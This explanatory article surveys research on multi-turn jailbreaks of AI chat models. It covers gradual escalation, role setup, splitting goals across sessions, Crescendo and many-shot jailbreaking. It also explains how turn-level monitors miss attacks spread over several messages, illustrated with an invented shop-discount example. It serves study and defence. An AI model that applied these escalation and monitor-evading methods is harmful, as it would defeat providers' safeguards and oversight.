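# Multi-turn jailbreaks of AI chat systems, and whether live, turn-by-turn use makes them harder

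## What is a multi-turn jailbreak, and what does a chat system remember?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce output its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as help with a weapon or with malicious software. A multi-turn jailbreak takes at least two turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), and its later messages rely on or adapt to the earlier ones. The targets are chat systems built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude.

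How much an attacker can do with a conversation depends on what the system carries over from one message to the next. Chat systems don't listen and remember the way a person does, so this section starts with what happens when someone presses "send".

### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model keeps nothing between calls. Each time it writes a reply, it works from its parameters, the fixed numbers that training produced, and from whatever text the surrounding software supplies. That text is the context. It includes the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and the conversation so far. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks under equal conditions, write one step of the process like this:

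$$r_t = M(q_t | H_{t-1})$$

Here $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $M$ is the model, $r_t$ is its reply, and $H_{t-1}$ is the history of all messages and replies before turn $t$. After the model replies, the software adds the new message and reply to the history, $H_t = H_{t-1} ∪ \{(q_t, r_t)\}$, and the next turn starts from this longer history.

In a three-turn conversation about gardening, the history $H_0$ starts empty. The user asks which vegetable grows in shade, and $r_1$ recommends spinach. The user then asks when to sow it. The software sends the first question and answer along with this new message, so the model can tell what "it" refers to, and $r_2$ can give a date for spinach. At the third turn, the user types only "How far apart?" The model receives this message along with the two earlier messages and their replies. Without that history, it could not tell that the question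 is about spinach.

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) start each conversation from a prior context $C_0$, which holds the system prompt and any other initial material, so $H_0$ is rarely empty. They also treat the reply as a random draw from a distribution. The same message with the same history can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next.

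According to Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API*, the programming interface for the Claude models is stateless by default, and developers who call it from their own software send the full history with every request. They may also write the earlier assistant messages by hand, so $H_{t-1}$ is whatever the developer supplies. If the developer had changed "spinach" to "chard" in the first reply, the third reply would have given the spacing for chard, and the formula would not show that anything had been edited.

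An interface can store a conversation even though the model does not. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls each text request "independent and stateless" but also offers to store the conversation, so that the developer sends only an identifier and the new message. The model's reply still depends on the history supplied to it, and OpenAI bills all the earlier text as input every time.

### Refusals, monitors and jailbreaks

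In refusal training, developers adjust the parameters of $M$ itself until it is likely to refuse harmful requests. They do this by giving it examples of such requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding the replies that people or other models prefer. $M$ can still produce other replies, and the probability of a refusal depends on the history as well as on the latest message.

Many providers add monitors, which are separate systems that check messages or replies in deployment and can block or flag them. An input monitor checks $q_t$, and an output monitor checks $r_t$. A monitor's observation scope is how much it checks at once, and Li and colleagues distinguish three scopes. A turn-level monitor inspects the current message and reply, a session-level monitor the whole dialogue, and a cross-session monitor several linked conversations. A turn-level monitor is stateless like the model, but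 it is not resent the history. It can therefore pass ten messages one by one that a reader of the whole conversation would have stopped.

In a single-message attack, the attacker puts everything meant to defeat the refusal training in $q_1$, where an input monitor can inspect it. A multi-turn attack spreads the objective across several messages. Each message may look harmless, and the request becomes recognisable only once enough context has built up, often through gradual escalation. Zhang and colleagues describe such an attack as a series of decisions about what to send, how to use the last reply, when to retry, when to change direction and when to stop.

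An attacker can send hundreds of prompts without carrying out a multi-turn attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation opens a fresh conversation, these are hundreds of single-turn attacks, because no message builds on another. Li and colleagues likewise distinguish multi-turn jailbreaks from "simply repeating or rephrasing a single malicious request".

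### Four things called "memory"

Arguments about whether chat systems forget often go wrong because "memory" can mean any of four stores of information, which belong to different parties.

The context of the current session is $H_{t-1}$ in the formula plus the system prompt. It is the only one of the four that a model needs in order to hold a conversation. Its maximum size, called the context window, is the most text a model can handle in a single request.

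Persistent memory is information that a product stores about a user and adds to the context of later sessions. It changes $C_0$, or enters partway through a conversation when the software looks something up. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on plan and region. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's memory is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise. Claude saves individual topics during a chat, so the next conversation can start with them.

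Persistent memory is selective, though, and users largely control it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT does not retain every detail of every conversation, and that temporary chats do not create or update memories. Anthropic offers "incognito" chats that are not saved to Claude's memory or the user's chat history. An attacker can therefore start fresh in a few clicks.

The provider's logs and account records are a third store, and the model normally receives none of it. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its programming interface for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or protection from harm requires it. These logs can contain prompts, replies and the outputs of classifiers, the automated systems that sort content by type. Approved customers can have their content excluded. User settings do not control this store the way they control persistent memory. OpenAI says that even with Memory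 off, ChatGPT can still make limited use of context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations. Anthropic says it keeps incognito chats on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans for at least 30 days for safety purposes.

In June 2026, Anthropic tightened its retention rule for its most capable models, which it calls covered models. It now keeps prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had a zero-retention agreement, because, it says, "some attacks only become visible across multiple requests". Under its *Covered Models* policy, eligible customers can still use some of these models without retention for a limited time in their own internal business applications. Real-time classifiers still check all traffic, but Anthropic has less material from these customers with which to connect one request to another afterwards.

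The fourth store belongs to the attacker. In the formal model of Li and colleagues, the attacker keeps a current strategy, a record of all messages and replies so far, and a shared state that links parallel conversations. In practice, this store might be a text file, a program's variables or a person's memory of earlier sessions. Retention settings don't affect it, and the attacker still has all of it after a session closes and the model loses its context.

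| Kind of memory | Consumer chat product | Bare programming interface | Voice assistant built on a live interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of the session | Yes; the product supplies it at each turn | Yes, if the caller sends it or the service stores it | Yes; the software may shorten or drop older talk |
| Persistent memory | Often, with user controls | No, unless the developer adds it | Not by default; the developer can supply earlier conversation |
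| Provider's logs and records | Yes | Usually, often for about 30 days; some customers have exemptions | Usually, on similar terms |
| Attacker's own notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The voice column describes assistants that developers build on interfaces such as OpenAI's GPT-Live. Household products such as Alexa or Siri may work differently.

### Two meanings of "real-time, turn-based"

People who suggest that live use makes jailbreaks harder may mean that the user must wait for each reply before sending the next message, or that the exchange runs under time limits. These conditions can occur separately. Correspondence chess has strict turns but allows days for each move, while people on a phone call pay by the minute but can talk over each other.

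Waiting for each reply slows a conversation down, but it also lets the attacker write $q_3$ in response to $r_2$. How useful that is depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues separate offline methods, which plan the whole sequence of messages before the conversation starts, from online methods, which compose each message using the history and feedback so far. Waiting only delays an attacker with a fixed script, while an attacker who adapts needs each reply to write the next message.

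An ordinary chat window imposes this order, but an API that lets callers write the assistant's earlier messages allows them to make up a ten-turn history and send it as one request. Under the definition of a turn given above, that counts as a single-turn attack because the model never wrote the replies. Turns are also less clearly separated in some voice systems. *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, OpenAI's guide to a voice interface that can listen and speak at the same time, describes a transcript that arrives in fragments, with no signal to mark a completed turn. Anyone monitoring such a conversation turn by turn must first decide where each turn begins and ends.

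The formula has no variable for time. Unless the software adds a date to the context, $M$ receives the same input whether the user took four seconds or four days to send the third message. Time limits come from the software around the model and are most visible in voice services. According to Google's *Session management with Live API*, audio-only sessions are limited to 15 minutes and sessions with video to 2 minutes, unless the developer turns on context compression, which removes the limit. A single connection lasts around 10 minutes, and the developer can resume a session on a new connection within two hours.

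OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API* covers an older voice interface that allows sessions of up to 60 minutes. The interface also has an optional idle timeout, after which the model says something like "Are you still there?" This would put mild pressure on a caller who needs time to think, but it does not end the call.

In long voice sessions, memory limits may matter most. GPT-Live has a default context window of 128,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text or audio). When a session uses more than 90 per cent of that window, OpenAI replaces the running voice engine within the same session and gives the new one the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of conversation history, with a summary of older messages where one is available. This could remove the messages an attacker used to prepare the jailbreak. If the monitor has access only to the model's current context,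 it could also lose the early messages that would have made the attacker's purpose plain.

### How researchers count a success

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, that a judge counts as successful. The judge is the person or model that decides whether a reply in an experiment counts as harmful. Judging is easier than monitoring a deployed system, because the judge is given the attacker's harmful goal and can score the reply against it, while a monitor has to infer the goal from the conversation.

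Success rates can be counted per attempt or per goal, and the two can differ widely. Suppose, for illustration, that attempts are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the experimenter allows ten attempts per goal and counts the goal as reached when any one of them works, the expected success rate per goal is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent, with the same model and the same attack. Zhang and colleagues count by goal. They use 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public test set, and report the percentage for which a judge decides that the model gave a response meeting the attacker's objective.

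The measured success rate also depends on the judge. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same attack outputs with different judges, some giving a yes-or-no verdict and one using a five-point scale, the rate changed substantially because the judges drew the line between partial progress and success in different places. Conversation length affects the rate too. Li and colleagues record a success if the judge's score reaches a set threshold at any turn within the budget, so letting a given conversation run longer can raise the rate but never lower it. A success rate is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without knowing the judge, the unit of counting and the budget.

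Several features of live chat could hinder both the attacker and the defender. An attacker has to wait for each reply, but can use it to write the next message. A time limit might cut off a slow build-up, but typed chat can run without one. Starting a new session discards the attacker's groundwork, along with every refusal and suspicious message that a session-level monitor could have used. A provider's 30 days of logs help only if a monitor or a person connects one session to the next.

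## How do attackers build up context before the prohibited request?

Suppose a shop instructs its chat assistant never to give more than 10 per cent off, and a customer wants 40 per cent off a coffee machine. If she asks outright, the assistant refuses. So she first asks why shops give discounts, and the assistant mentions late deliveries, damaged boxes and loyal customers. She asks what a generous apology for a late delivery would look like, and it suggests a large discount if the delay spoiled an occasion. She asks for a sample message a shop might send, and it writes a polite paragraph offering 40 per cent off. Then she says that her own machine arrived a week after her mother's birthday, and asks the assistant to add her name and order number to the message.

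Only the last request is for something the shop forbids. By then the assistant has already written most of the forbidden text into the conversation. The shop is invented, but real multi-turn jailbreaks often have this structure.

### Four ways of organising an attack

Li and colleagues finished a literature search in August 2026 and sorted the 45 attack methods they found by how the attacker organises the harmful intent. In their formal model, the attacker makes two choices at every turn, which in simplified notation look like this:

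$$\text{strategy} \sim \mu(\text{last strategy}, \text{all conversations}, \text{notes})$$

$$\text{message} \sim \pi(\text{goal}, \text{this conversation}, \text{strategy}, \text{notes})$$

The attacker first picks a strategy using the rule $\mu$, then writes the next message using the rule $\pi$. Both choices, like the model's replies, are random draws, shown by the sign $\sim$. For the coffee customer, the goal is the 40 per cent discount, the strategy is to cite a late delivery, and the message is whatever she types next.

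Each of the four classes puts the work into a different part of this model. The table gives the pure form of each.

| Class | What changes from turn to turn | What stays fixed | Where the intent becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating the dialogue | The content of the messages | The way of choosing a strategy; one conversation | In the whole session |
| Revising the strategy | The route to the goal | The goal; one conversation | Usually in the whole session |
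| Exploring branches | Which of several conversations the attacker extends or drops | The goal, which stays in one piece | Across related branches |
| Splitting the goal over sessions | The part of the goal that the attacker pursues | The separation between sessions | Across linked sessions |

The coffee customer escalates over several messages. Her last message asks for a name and an order number to be added to some text, which is a routine request for a shop assistant. A person who reads the whole session can see that she was working toward something prohibited, but a monitor that reads only the last message would miss this.

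She would be revising her strategy if complaining about the late delivery got her nowhere and she complained about a damaged box instead. The name of this class is a little misleading, because Li and colleagues also include attacks that never revise anything, such as a fixed schedule of increasingly direct questions. They include a method if the attacker plans the route to the goal, whether before or during the conversation. They judge that, for six of the methods in this class, a single message is enough to expose the attacker's intent.

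The customer could explore branches by keeping several versions of the conversation open, arguing from the late delivery in one and from the damaged box in another, and continuing with whichever gets the friendlier reply. This counts as exploring branches only if what she learns in one guides what she does in another. Each branch on its own shows only a mildly persistent customer, so a monitor has to compare the branches to detect the search.

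Attackers can also split the goal across sessions, so that no single session has to contain the prohibited request. The customer could ask in one chat how the shop's discount codes are built, in a second which letters stand for her branch, and in a third how a code shows the percentage. She could then write a 40 per cent code herself. A monitor that checks each session separately would detect only routine questions about codes.

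The evidence for the last column of the table is uneven. Li and colleagues ran experiments on escalation and strategy revision, but found no implementations of branching or session splitting that suited controlled tests. Their conclusions about the visibility of those two classes therefore rest on analysis. The literature on both is also thin, with only eight of the 45 methods exploring branches and only three splitting the goal over sessions.

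One method can belong to several classes. About 40 of the 45 escalate the dialogue and about 30 plan a strategy, so most do both. A dataset of human-written jailbreaks has three labels. Two reviewers independently gave the same labels to 40 of the 45 methods. Most of their disputes were about whether an attacker revised the strategy during the attack or only beforehand, and whether several branches were coordinated. The labels are most useful for listing the elements a method combines, because a monitor needs enough scope to cover all of them.

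### Three forms of escalation

In the first form, each message asks for a small change to something the model has just written. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) compares this to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. The attacker can refer to the earlier text as "it" or "that", so the message doesn't have to name the forbidden content. An input monitor that searches single messages for dangerous words will therefore find little.

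In the second form, the attacker sets up a role or situation in which a later request seems legitimate. The coffee customer might say that she trains new shop staff, ask the assistant to play a manager who can approve any discount, and practise a few ordinary complaints with it before bringing up her own order. Her last message could be as blunt as the one the assistant would have refused at the start, but the model now reads it in a different setting. An attacker can also describe a role in a single message, but after several turns the history contains the model's own replies in that role. Li and colleagues place this form in a broader group of methods that manipulate context, along with analogies and gradual drift away from the original instructions.

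The third form breaks the goal into harmless-looking questions whose answers together provide what the attacker wants. The three questions about discount codes are an example, if the customer asks them all in one chat. The questions need not escalate, and their order may hardly matter. Either the attacker combines the answers or the model does so as it reasons through the conversation. A session-level monitor has access to all the questions and answers, but it still has to detect the goal behind them. If the attacker asks the same questions in separate sessions, the attack also falls into the session-splitting class, and this monitor can no longer check them together.

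Testers still use all three forms on recent models. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study, Conley and Chang (2026) attacked 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used five families of strategy: role-play, breaking information up and reassembling it, step-by-step escalation, ambiguous context and reframing refused requests. Every model was vulnerable to some of the multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product, so their results describe refusal training more than the services people use.

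### Crescendo

Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft published in April 2024, is an attack of the first form. The attacker opens with a general question related to the prohibited task, then moves towards the task by referring to the model's own replies. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals and no strange strings of characters. Li and colleagues classify Crescendo as both escalation and strategy revision, because the attacker changes course when the model refuses.

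According to Russinovich and colleagues, jailbreak benchmarks at the time tested only single messages. They first ran the attack by hand on ten prohibited tasks, including misinformation, hate speech and instructions for illegal activities, with at most four attempts per task. The targets were GPT-4 in ChatGPT, two Gemini models, Claude 2, Claude 3, and two of Meta's LLaMA models. They counted 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task as successes. In two of these, on Google's Gemini service, an output filter was triggered after the model had complied, so the refusal training had failed but the product as a whole had not. They confirmed these two successes by using the same model without the filter.

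They then built a tool that uses GPT-4 to write each message after reading the target's last reply. GPT-4 also judged whether the reply fulfilled the task. A further GPT-4 step checked the judge's reasoning, because the judge sometimes found that a reply met the goal but did not mark it as a success. The researchers also reviewed the highest-scoring results by hand. The tool made ten independent attempts at each of 50 harmful goals from AdvBench, a public test set, with at most ten rounds per attempt. It could also backtrack, which means removing a refused turn from the conversation.

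The tool succeeded in 56.2 per cent of attempts against GPT-4 and reached 49 of the 50 goals at least once. Against Gemini Pro, it succeeded in 82.6 per cent of attempts and reached all 50 goals. The competing attack with the highest success rate per attempt on GPT-4 succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts and reached 76 per cent of goals. If every attempt had been independent and had the same 40 per cent chance, ten tries per goal would have reached more than 99 per cent of the goals. Some goals must therefore have been much harder than others, which the average over attempts does not show.

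The paper's headline claim is that Crescendo's performance on GPT-4 was "29-61% higher" than that of other methods. These percentages express the gap as a share of Crescendo's own success rate. In percentage points, the lead was between 16 and 34, which is still large, but reading the headline figures as percentage points would nearly double it.

On another 15 tasks, the tool usually needed fewer than five turns. Against each of the five models tested, however, it achieved at least two of the tasks with its opening message alone in its fastest run. These successes were single-turn jailbreaks, mostly on misinformation tasks, which suggests that the models guarded some topics poorly however a user approached them.

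A small experiment gives better evidence than the headline success rates that the earlier turns helped, because it separates the build-up from the request more cleanly. Russinovich and colleagues took a three-message conversation that led LLaMA-2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word, and measured how likely the reply was to open with "Sure" instead of the "I" that usually began a refusal. With all three messages, the probability was 99.9 per cent. Without the first message, it was 17.3 per cent. When the last message named the word instead of referring to the model's own text, the probability fell below 1 per cent. The experiment covered one model, one mild task and only the first word of the reply, so it cannot establish how large the effect is elsewhere.

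GPT-4, Claude 3 and LLaMA-2 all date from 2023 or early 2024, and their developers have since released several generations of successors. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a current product would respond.

#### How the vendors responded

Russinovich and colleagues reported Crescendo to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft three months before publishing it. None of the companies asked for a delay, and one worked with them to improve its filters.

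In an April 2024 blog post, Microsoft described changes to its own products, including its Copilot assistants. Its filters had missed the Crescendo attack because they checked each prompt separately and no single prompt was a threat. Microsoft extended the filters to check the pattern of the whole conversation. Giving the existing detectors this longer text, without improving them, "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo", although Microsoft published no figure. The company also added a separate AI detector trained on examples of attacks.

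*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports an automated test of Crescendo on a model protected by "circuit breakers", a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output. A judge model scored 54.2 per cent of the attacks as successful. Earlier research had found an average of 3.8 per cent for various single-message attacks that the defence had not been trained on. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different experiments and each Crescendo attempt had up to ten turns and ten backtracks. The judge was not always reliable, and the researchers carried out five attacks by hand to make sure they met their definition of success.

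Russinovich and colleagues presented the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. A few weeks earlier, in *Crescendo*, a short account for a wider audience, Russinovich and Salem (2025) wrote that they knew of no defences against multi-turn jailbreaks apart from output filters. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's post from the year before, which credits an input filter with a significant reduction. Russinovich and Salem also note that the attack does not work on systems that keep no conversation history, but a chat product needs that history.

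### People, scripts and planning models

The same escalation can come from a person, a fixed script or another language model. A script is cheap to run and easy to repeat, but it cannot recover if the target refuses a message or answers unexpectedly. A planning model uses each reply to work out what went wrong and write the next message. Optimisers fall between the two. These programs choose among prepared options by numerical score, without reasoning about the conversation in words.

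Li and colleagues compared these three kinds of automated attacker within one existing attack framework. Each had 100 harmful goals, at most seven turns and the same number of retries. The fixed attacker followed a single plan. The optimiser mostly chose the plan with the best score so far from a pool. The planning model also chose from a pool, but only after reading the whole history. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the table shows the share of goals each attacker reached.

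| Target model | Fixed plan | Optimiser | Planning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

The planning model did best on every target, beating the fixed plan by 20 to 28 percentage points. Li and colleagues changed several things at once between the conditions, including the number of plans available, so the table doesn't show how much of that lead came from reading the replies. The choice of target mattered more than the choice of attacker. The fixed plan reached more goals on DeepSeek-V3 than the planning model did on Llama-3.3-70B or Gemini 3.1 Flash.

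Russinovich and colleagues also found that adapting to the target helps. They replayed questions that had worked against one model, unchanged, against GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The replayed questions still worked for most tasks, but less well than questions written for the target, and on a few tasks they almost never worked. Some referred to text that only the original model had written.

People could do better than the automated tool, at least in 2024. When the automated version of Crescendo failed on nine of 100 goals from HarmBench, the researchers achieved all nine by hand. They knew the method better than almost anyone, so their success shows the tool's limits more than what an ordinary user could do. The tool used GPT-4 to write the attacks, and GPT-4 sometimes refused because of its own safety training, a problem human attackers don't have. But the tool could run far more conversations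 than a person would. Ten attempts at each of 50 goals make 500 conversations for every target model, and few people would type those by hand.

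## Why can earlier conversation weaken a later refusal?

The shop assistant would have refused a 40 per cent discount at the first message, but it granted one at the fourth, when the model had a longer conversation history to work from. Researchers have several explanations for the effect of that history. More than one can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the model continues the pattern of its context. If a prompt contains several English sentences, each followed by a French translation, a large enough language model will translate the next sentence too, which researchers call in-context learning. A conversation in which the assistant answers every question is also a pattern, and another answer continues it, so each earlier answer should make a refusal less likely. It shouldn't matter whether the model wrote the earlier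 replies or an attacker made them up.

The model may also stay consistent with what it has already said. An assistant that has written a message offering 40 per cent off would contradict itself if it refused to add a name to the message. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, suggest that earlier concessions can encourage later ones in this way. This effect is hard to separate from pattern continuation, because a stateless model has no record of which replies it actually wrote. The main difference is that a pattern of answering could carry over from any subject, while consistency requires the earlier reply to be relevant to the new request.

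A third explanation is that a harmful request at the tenth turn differs from most of the examples used in safety training, which, according to Salmani and Lewis, are short and contain a single prompt. If this is right, refusals should weaken after any long conversation, even a harmless one, and training on long conversations should help.

Finally, early instructions may lose influence as text accumulates, because models use information unevenly across a long context. This explanation fits rules stated in the context, such as the shop's 10 per cent limit in the system prompt, better than rules that refusal training has put into the model's fixed parameters. If it is correct, adding even irrelevant text should weaken an early rule, and repeating the rule near the end should restore its influence.

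Researchers have tested these ideas mainly by asking whether the amount of earlier context matters, or its order and content.

### Does the amount of context matter?

The best-known evidence that the amount of earlier conversation matters is many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024. The attacker fills one long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a new question. Because the attack takes a single turn, it tests whether a model continues a pattern when there has been no real conversation.

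As *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) recounts, Anil and colleagues found a power law across several models and types of jailbreak:

$$-\log p(n) \approx C n^{-\beta}$$

Here $p(n)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the harmful reply after $n$ examples, and $C$ and $\beta$ are positive constants fitted to the data. With invented values of 16 for $C$ and 0.5 for $\beta$, the probability is 0.03 per cent after four examples, 1.8 per cent after 16, 14 per cent after 64 and 37 per cent after 256. It stays low at first and then climbs quickly, so a test with few examples could make a model look safe. The law describes the probability of a reply and does not directly give an attack success rate.

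*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduced the relationship on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. *PANDAS* (2025), which focused on models of about that size, found that adding examples did not consistently make attacks more successful. This may be because small models retain long contexts poorly or because developers had trained some of them against such attacks.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) puts pattern continuation into mathematical form, for models that also take images. It treats the model as if it were weighing up whether it is in a safe or a harmful mode of behaviour. In simplified notation:

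$$\log \frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{context})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{context})} = \sum_i w_i - \log \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

Safety training sets $\lambda$, the probability of the safe mode before any examples, and $w_i$ is the evidence that example $i$ adds for the harmful mode. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of safety and each harmful example doubles the odds of the harmful mode, ten examples make the two modes about equally likely. An example of refusal would have a negative $w_i$. In this simplified version, the order of the examples doesn't matter because the $w_i$ are added together.

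Salmani and Lewis studied much longer exchanges that the model does take part in. They tested three open models, each talking with a second copy of itself that played a user who kept pressing for one of two harmful goals, either specialised medical advice or information about building weapons. For the first six turns, each side wrote two alternative messages at each step, and the researchers followed every branch. They then ran 2,500 unbranched conversations of 51 turns for each combination of model and goal. The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard 4, an automated safety classifier, classed as safe.

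| Model | Goal | Turn 1 | Turn 6 | Turn 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Each column covers only the replies at that turn, so the extra turns do not inflate the figures. The share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points over the first five additional turns, but by only 16 to 23 points over the next 45. Length therefore cannot have had the same effect at every turn, and whatever caused most of the drop needed only a few exchanges.

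Salmani and Lewis also found that the simulated user's messages generally became milder while the replies kept getting worse. The harmfulness of the latest message therefore can't explain the decline, unless the classifier missed harmful requests that referred back to earlier text. They say they did not isolate the effect of length, because the number of turns, the user's pressure and the model's concessions all grew together. They also used only two goals, and the judge may have rated borderline replies more harshly after a hostile conversation.

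### Does the order matter?

Li and colleagues, whose classification of attacks appears above, tried to separate the effect of the amount of context from the effect of its organisation. They approached each of 100 harmful goals in three ways: asking directly, repeating the request up to ten times with slight rewording after each refusal, and starting with safe, related topics and escalating within ten turns. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the table shows the share of goals reached.

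| Target model | Direct request | Repeated request | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition raised the direct request's success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points, while escalation raised it by 39 to 62, so having more turns was clearly not enough to produce the larger increase. The comparison doesn't quite show that the order of the turns caused it, though, because the conversation history also differs. It fills up with refusals when an attacker repeats a refused request, but with answers when the attacker escalates.

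Those refusals may have encouraged further refusal. If ten attempts on GPT-4o had been independent, each with a 12 per cent chance of success, they would have reached about 72 per cent of the goals instead of 18. The goals varied in difficulty, which explains part of the gap, and the accumulated refusals could explain some of the rest. Refusals also tend to be shorter than answers, so the conversation histories may not have contained similar amounts of text. A better control would be to ask ten harmless, unrelated questions before making the blunt request.

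The second comparison by Li and colleagues comes closer to this. They asked seven models a series of preparatory questions, then one of 50 harmful questions. They kept the number of turns the same but varied the preparatory questions, which rose in severity, stayed mild or came in random order.

| Target model | Rising severity | Mild throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
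| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Rising severity never did worse than the alternatives, but it often did no better or barely better. Its lead on Qwen2 was two or three questions out of 50. It beat both alternatives by a wide margin only on Llama-3.

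On the two Vicuna models, keeping the questions mild worked exactly as well as escalating them, so escalation wasn't necessary there. Random order worked far less well than either. One possible reason is that a severe question near the start drew a refusal, which then stayed in the history, but the published results don't establish this. Li and colleagues conclude only that their results are consistent with the organisation of the context having some effect beyond its volume. The tables don't support a much stronger conclusion, and all the models in them date from 2023 or 2024.

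Changing the questions also changes the model's replies, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. A separate team, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), avoided this problem in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* by editing the recorded history and keeping the final request the same. Shuffling the earlier scenes substantially reduced compliance, even though their content was the same, and cutting the history short also reduced it. But keeping the last two scenes gave lower compliance than keeping only the last one, so more context did not always help the attacker.

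The shuffling result counts against the simple sum above, in which order has no effect. It fits better with a model that uses the history to interpret the latest message. In a shuffled conversation, "that" may refer to the wrong text or to nothing.

The attack depended only partly on the conversation history. On Llama-3-8B, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that removing the history lowered the success rate by 25.5 points. The full attack had succeeded on 94 per cent of goals in the same test set, which leaves roughly 68 per cent without the history. Much of the attack's effect must therefore have come from how it framed each request.

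### What does an earlier refusal do?

When Li, Zhang and colleagues inserted a refusal into the conversation history, compliance fell wherever they put it. It fell most when the refusal came late or replaced the opening scene. This result supports both pattern continuation and consistency as explanations, and it helps explain why automated attackers backtrack.

Earlier research supports the same conclusion. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Singhania and colleagues in which attacks succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time in conversations that began with a refusal, compared with 54.7 per cent otherwise. That comparison is observational, and a model would probably refuse later any request that it refuses at once. In a 2023 experiment, however, Wei and colleagues found that adding invented examples of refusal to the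 context made attacks less successful.

Jordan's own experiment shows that an earlier refusal does not always lead to another. In August 2026, Jordan tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google using a technique in which someone makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. The 60 small requests were mild, each asking for an opinion on which institution of a given kind deserved a particular criticism. The larger version demanded a full ranking, presented as objectively correct, along with insults for anyone who disagreed.

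Each model received every small request ten times in each of three conditions: on its own, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, and after the larger version of the request. A response counted as compliance only if two judge models from other companies both classified it that way.

| Model | Small request alone | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
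| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The harmless question made every model less likely to comply, by 17.8 percentage points on average, so earlier conversation does not always weaken refusals. Pattern continuation may explain this, since a model that has just given a neutral, factual answer might keep answering that way and decline to single anyone out.

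The refused larger request raised compliance on four of Anthropic's models and lowered it on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to distinguish from chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro started with similar compliance rates, so the starting rate doesn't explain the difference between them.

In a fourth condition, the models first refused a large request on an unrelated topic. All nine then complied less than they did after the related request, which favours consistency as an explanation over a simple count of refusals. Jordan suggests that the outcome depends on how much the model's refusal ruled out. For example, a model that has declined to present a ranking as objective fact can still offer one opinion without contradicting itself.

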